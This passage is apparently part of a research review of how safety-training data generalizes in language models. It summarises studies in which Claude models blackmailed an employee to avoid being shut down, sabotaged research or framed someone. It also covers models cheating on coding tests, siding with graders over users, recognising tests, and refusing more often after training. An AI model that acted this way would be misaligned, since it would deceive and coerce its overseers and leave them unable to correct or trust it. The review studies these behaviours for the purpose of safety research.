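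The method also worked unevenly on datasets from other research. For data that teaches a model to claim consciousness, the prompted model's average score was 27.4%, close to the fine-tuned model's 31.5%. For insecure code, the prompt caused no broad misalignment, although fine-tuning on the code does. Graham and colleagues suggest that a prompt can't override a model's safety training. If so, the method will tend to miss cases where fine-tuning damages safety training, which are the cases developers most need to find.

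How well prompting predicts the effects of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) seems to depend a great deal on the model's earlier training. When Hunter and colleagues put eight examples of a trait in the prompt, the changes in behavior had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the effects of SFT on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, but only 0.16 on the instruction-tuned version of the same model. A system prompt describing the trait worked better on instruction-tuned models, with a correlation of 0.58.

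The format of the examples can also determine the result. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of harmful financial or sports advice. When the advice appeared as an assistant's earlier answers, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 30 to 32 percentage points more often than when the same text appeared as documents to consult. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%. Several other models showed no such difference. A developer who sees no change after putting training examples in a prompt therefore can't conclude that training on the data would be safe, because the format may have been wrong or the model may be one that this kind of prompt doesn't affect.

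## Training data unlike the test that generalized anyway

Coverage and distance measures are based on the assumption that safety training carries over best to requests that resemble the training data. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported gains from several datasets that looked very different from the tests. One of these datasets matched the results of a dataset made to resemble the test, while using a small fraction as much text.

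### Advice instead of practice

Anthropic tests its models with honeypots, fictional scenarios that tempt them to misbehave. In one, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which the model could use to blackmail him. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed him. Almost all their safety training had consisted of chats without tools, and Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think this lack of tool use was largely responsible. A coverage grid that included tool use as a dimension would have revealed the gap.

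The researchers first used Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the test, kept the answers in which the model did not misbehave, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. They also tried a very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automated defenses should be allowed to do without human approval. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over honeypots about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

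| Training data | Size (millions of tokens) | Misaligned behavior (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Test-like scenarios, ordinary answers | 30 | 15 |
| Test-like scenarios, answers with ethical reasoning | about 30 | about 3 |
| Larger set of the same kind | about 85 | about 1 |
| Advice to users | 3 | about 1 |

The advice data matched the largest test-like dataset with about 1/28 as much text. The post's introduction gives the result for the advice data as zero. Kutasov and colleagues did not calculate distances between the training data and the test, but most measures would have put the test-like scenarios much closer.

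The model trained on the advice data also had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehavior than the honeypots. Claude Sonnet 4.5's training included scenarios like those in the test, which made the test a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

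Much of the effect came from the answers. In both of the 30-million-token datasets, the model resists temptation every time. To get the better answers, the researchers instructed the model to, for example, think carefully about its role and act openly, then deleted the instruction before training. For the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the rate of misaligned behavior was 19% instead of about 1%. The rewriting didn't change the requests, so any measure based only on requests would have scored the two versions the same.

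The advice data was still related to the test. To generate it, the researchers gave a model a summary of the behavior they were worried about and asked it for relevant principles from the constitution. The dilemmas therefore raised moral questions similar to those in the test, but in a different setting. A text embedding would probably fail to capture much of this similarity, but a language model reading the data might detect it.

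### Documents, stories and unused tools

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well, then fine-tuned it on ordinary chats. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations with users. A large mixture of documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This took much more text than the advice data did, since a similar collection of over 300 million tokens lowered the rate only to 25%.

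Training on documents taught the model the constitution's content better than training on chats that conveyed the same information. The researchers suggest that a model gets most of its knowledge from documents during pretraining, and that chats mainly teach it how to use that knowledge. The benefits of training on documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

In another experiment, the researchers added descriptions of tools and more varied system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model) to chats used for reinforcement learning. The user's requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for answering them, but the model still improved faster on the honeypots. The researchers call the reduction in misaligned behavior substantial in the post's introduction, but small but significant in the detailed results. Here a coverage measure might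 have predicted the improvement, because the added tools partly filled the gap that the researchers blamed for the original failures.

### The same fine-tuning data, two different values

The effect of a dataset can also depend on the model's earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained each model on synthetic documents that discussed a model spec, which is a document describing how a developer wants its models to behave.

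In a toy experiment, researchers gave two copies of Llama-3.1-8B different specs. Both specs listed the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by a concern for affordability and the other by a liking for American culture. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on the same chats about cheese. The model with the affordability spec came to prefer affordable options in art, transportation and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The effects were weaker in models that were given the specs but not fine-tuned on the cheese chats.

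A forecast based only on the fine-tuning data would be the same for both models, so it would have to be wrong about at least one of them. Bayes' rule gives a simplified picture of why. If A and B are two possible explanations of the data, then

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [ P(data | A) / P(data | B) ] · [ P(A) / P(B) ]

The cheese chats fit both explanations equally well, so the first ratio on the right is 1. If the earlier documents made affordability four times as plausible as patriotism, it is still four times as plausible after the chats. Language models don't explicitly do this calculation, but it shows how the starting model can determine the outcome when the examples are ambiguous.

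The researchers then used the method on a safety problem. In their test, they put the model in charge of a company's email and let it discover that it might be replaced. The fine-tuning data consisted of single-turn chats without tools. Training on both the documents and the chats reduced the rate of misaligned behavior from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning without the documents, on chats that included written reasoning, left the rates at 48% and 14%.

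Training on the documents also meant that 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data was needed for a given result. But with large amounts of fine-tuning data that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents. Both versions were then close to zero, so a harder test might still show a difference. The documents were more similar to the test than their format suggests, because the spec discussed self-preservation directly and explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment.

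Li and colleagues also compared three specs with the same five rules. One only stated the rules, another also explained the reasons for them, and the third divided them into many subrules. Both longer versions led to better generalization. Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the subrules, and 2% with the explanations.

### Rewarding good behavior in one field

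OpenAI found similar transfer in reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) generated realistic conversations to test traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The conversations covered 15 traits and 12 fields, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own criteria for scoring the model's answer.

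The researchers replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations and compared the result with a model trained on the standard mixture with the same amount of compute. The new model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests, and its scores averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. It improved by a statistically significant amount on 30 tests and got significantly worse on three.

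For a stricter test, Jagadeesh and colleagues used only health conversations for the 5%. The model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health and got significantly worse on one. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Health conversations should cover almost none of these coding tasks at any reasonable radius, so radius coverage would have predicted little benefit. In the other direction, a model trained without health or science conversations still improved on health tests.

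The improvement depended on the scoring criteria. Seven of ten representative tests improved significantly with the original criteria, but none did when the researchers used the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead. Measuring the prompts would again not have revealed this difference, because they were identical in both runs.

The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests, where refusing is sometimes correct, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in ordinary chats. But refusals do not explain the whole gain, because the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers compared only prompts that neither model refused.

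### Learning a reason or a character

Both companies suggest that examples can teach a model something more general than the right response to a particular request. Kutasov and colleagues emphasize the reasons given in the examples. If an answer avoids blackmail without comment, the model may object to blackmail, or it may have ignored the opportunity or expected the attempt to fail. An answer that explains why blackmail would be wrong is evidence that the model objects to it, and the same objection applies to sabotage and fraud. In the Bayesian picture, adding this reasoning changes the first ratio, while the earlier documents change the second.

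A related idea is that a pretrained model can imitate many characters, and later training selects and reshapes the one that acts as the assistant. In situations the safety data doesn't cover, the model may fall back on pretraining text about AI systems, including science fiction in which they behave badly. Kutasov and colleagues found some support for this. In a honeypot about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on insecure code could similarly strengthen a malicious character, which would explain emergent misalignment, while training on good medical advice could strengthen an honest one.

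The evidence for this mechanism is mostly indirect. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why several of their methods work. They are also unsure whether the stories need to show psychological health, as theirs did, or whether showing kind and ethical AI systems is enough.

A measure that captured this kind of learning would have to account for the requests, the answers, the starting model and, in reinforcement learning, the scoring criteria. Methods based on activations or gradients meet some of these requirements. The advice data with and without rewritten answers would be a good test of such a measure, but no one seems to have published this test.

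Another approach is to measure which behaviors tend to change together. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared many alignment tests across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average rank correlation between two tests was only 0.107. Their own test of beneficial traits correlated more strongly with the others, averaging 0.25 and reaching 0.84 with one test of deception. A developer could use such correlations to guess how far an improvement will spread, but they are a weak basis for a forecast because the averages are low and newer models often improve on many tests for unrelated reasons.

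### Doubts about the evidence

Anthropic and OpenAI tested their own models, partly with internal tests that outsiders can't run. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, an outside replication, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) made their own training data and reproduced OpenAI's main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, but the results were much weaker on two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. They suspect that their data was not good enough to improve these models and that newer models had less room for improvement. If so, a forecast would need to account for how good the data is relative to the model.

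Models may also behave better because they recognize a test. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models pretrained before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so those models could not have read about it, but they could still have noticed that the situation was artificial. At OpenAI, 16 of the 53 tests used real user data, and the model trained on beneficial traits did better on 14 of those 16. Test recognition therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect, though the average gain on these tests was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 across all 53.

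It is also unclear how often training data this unlike the test generalizes. Kutasov and colleagues describe the advice dataset as the best they developed among those unlike the test, and say that trying many variants was important to their work. One success chosen from many attempts shows that such transfer is possible, but not that a developer should expect it from a new dataset. To build or test a way of forecasting generalization, researchers would also need the datasets that failed to generalize, and few of these are public.

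Finally, the training data may be less different from the tests than it appears. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a test of cheating in code and their own test of truthfulness may both depend on a general tendency to be honest, and they consider this part of their hypothesis. If so, similarity between training data and tests would still matter, but topic and format would be the wrong things to compare.

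### When variety spreads the wrong lesson

Broad generalization is harmful if the model learns the wrong thing. One concern is reward-seeking, where a model optimizes its answers for whatever grades them instead of doing the intended task. A model could learn this even if nobody meant to reward that behavior.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies how unrewarded traits spread, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In a simple form, suppose a small training step multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(ηr), where r is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities. If a share p of answers has some trait, that share changes by approximately

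η · p(1 − p) · (r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ is the average reward of answers with the trait and r₀ is the average reward of the others. With η = 0.5, p = 0.2 and rewards of 0.7 and 0.5, the share rises by 1.6 percentage points. If p is 0.01, it rises by only 0.1 points, and if no answer has the trait, nothing changes. In the paper's toy model, a trait that played no part in the reward rose when it was correlated with good answers and fell when the correlation was negative.

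This suggests that a developer could make a forecast before reinforcement learning by sampling answers from the starting model, scoring them, and comparing the average reward of answers with and without a trait. The forecast would apply only to the start of training, because both p and the rewards change as the model learns.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that variety in reinforcement learning is one such pressure, making reward-seeking more likely to emerge. For example, a model that makes 10,000 attempts at one type of task can practice a skill specific to that task 10,000 times. If the developer spreads the attempts over 100 types of task, each specific skill gets only 100 attempts,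 but working out what the scorer rewards is useful in all 10,000.

In the toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking the dominant strategy even if it is very unlikely at the start. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

The experimental evidence is limited. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined four stages of a reinforcement learning run for o3 that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that another authority, such as its users, wanted something else. Later versions sided more with the grader. This fits the theory, but the later versions had also had more training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety. When a forum user repeated the experiment with the open model Olmo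 3, the effect did not appear, as vigji (2026) reports in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*

The argument about variety applies to any strategy that works everywhere, including honesty. Which strategy spreads should depend on how well the scorers distinguish good work from work that only looks good. Training on OpenAI's health conversations, with criteria written for beneficial behavior, reduced cheating on coding tests. But Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to prevent a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

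Researchers have also debated online whether to broaden alignment training. One researcher proposed including high-stakes decisions, such as whether to evade human control, in many settings, instead of hoping that training on ordinary chats will generalize to them. A critic replied that Anthropic seemed to have tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model had become better at recognizing tests. The proposer wondered whether the scenarios had been too few and too similar. Another participant doubted that anyone knows which dimensions to broaden. The proposer also accepted that a model trained to be honest might learn to be honest only when someone can check.

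*Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) distinguishes changing a model's actions from changing its motivations. In inoculation prompting, for example, developers tell a model during training that cheating is allowed, so that it will connect cheating with following instructions and not with a desire for reward. The training might instead strengthen the desire for reward and teach the model to act on it only in certain environments. Puria argues that researchers cannot yet predict which will happen.
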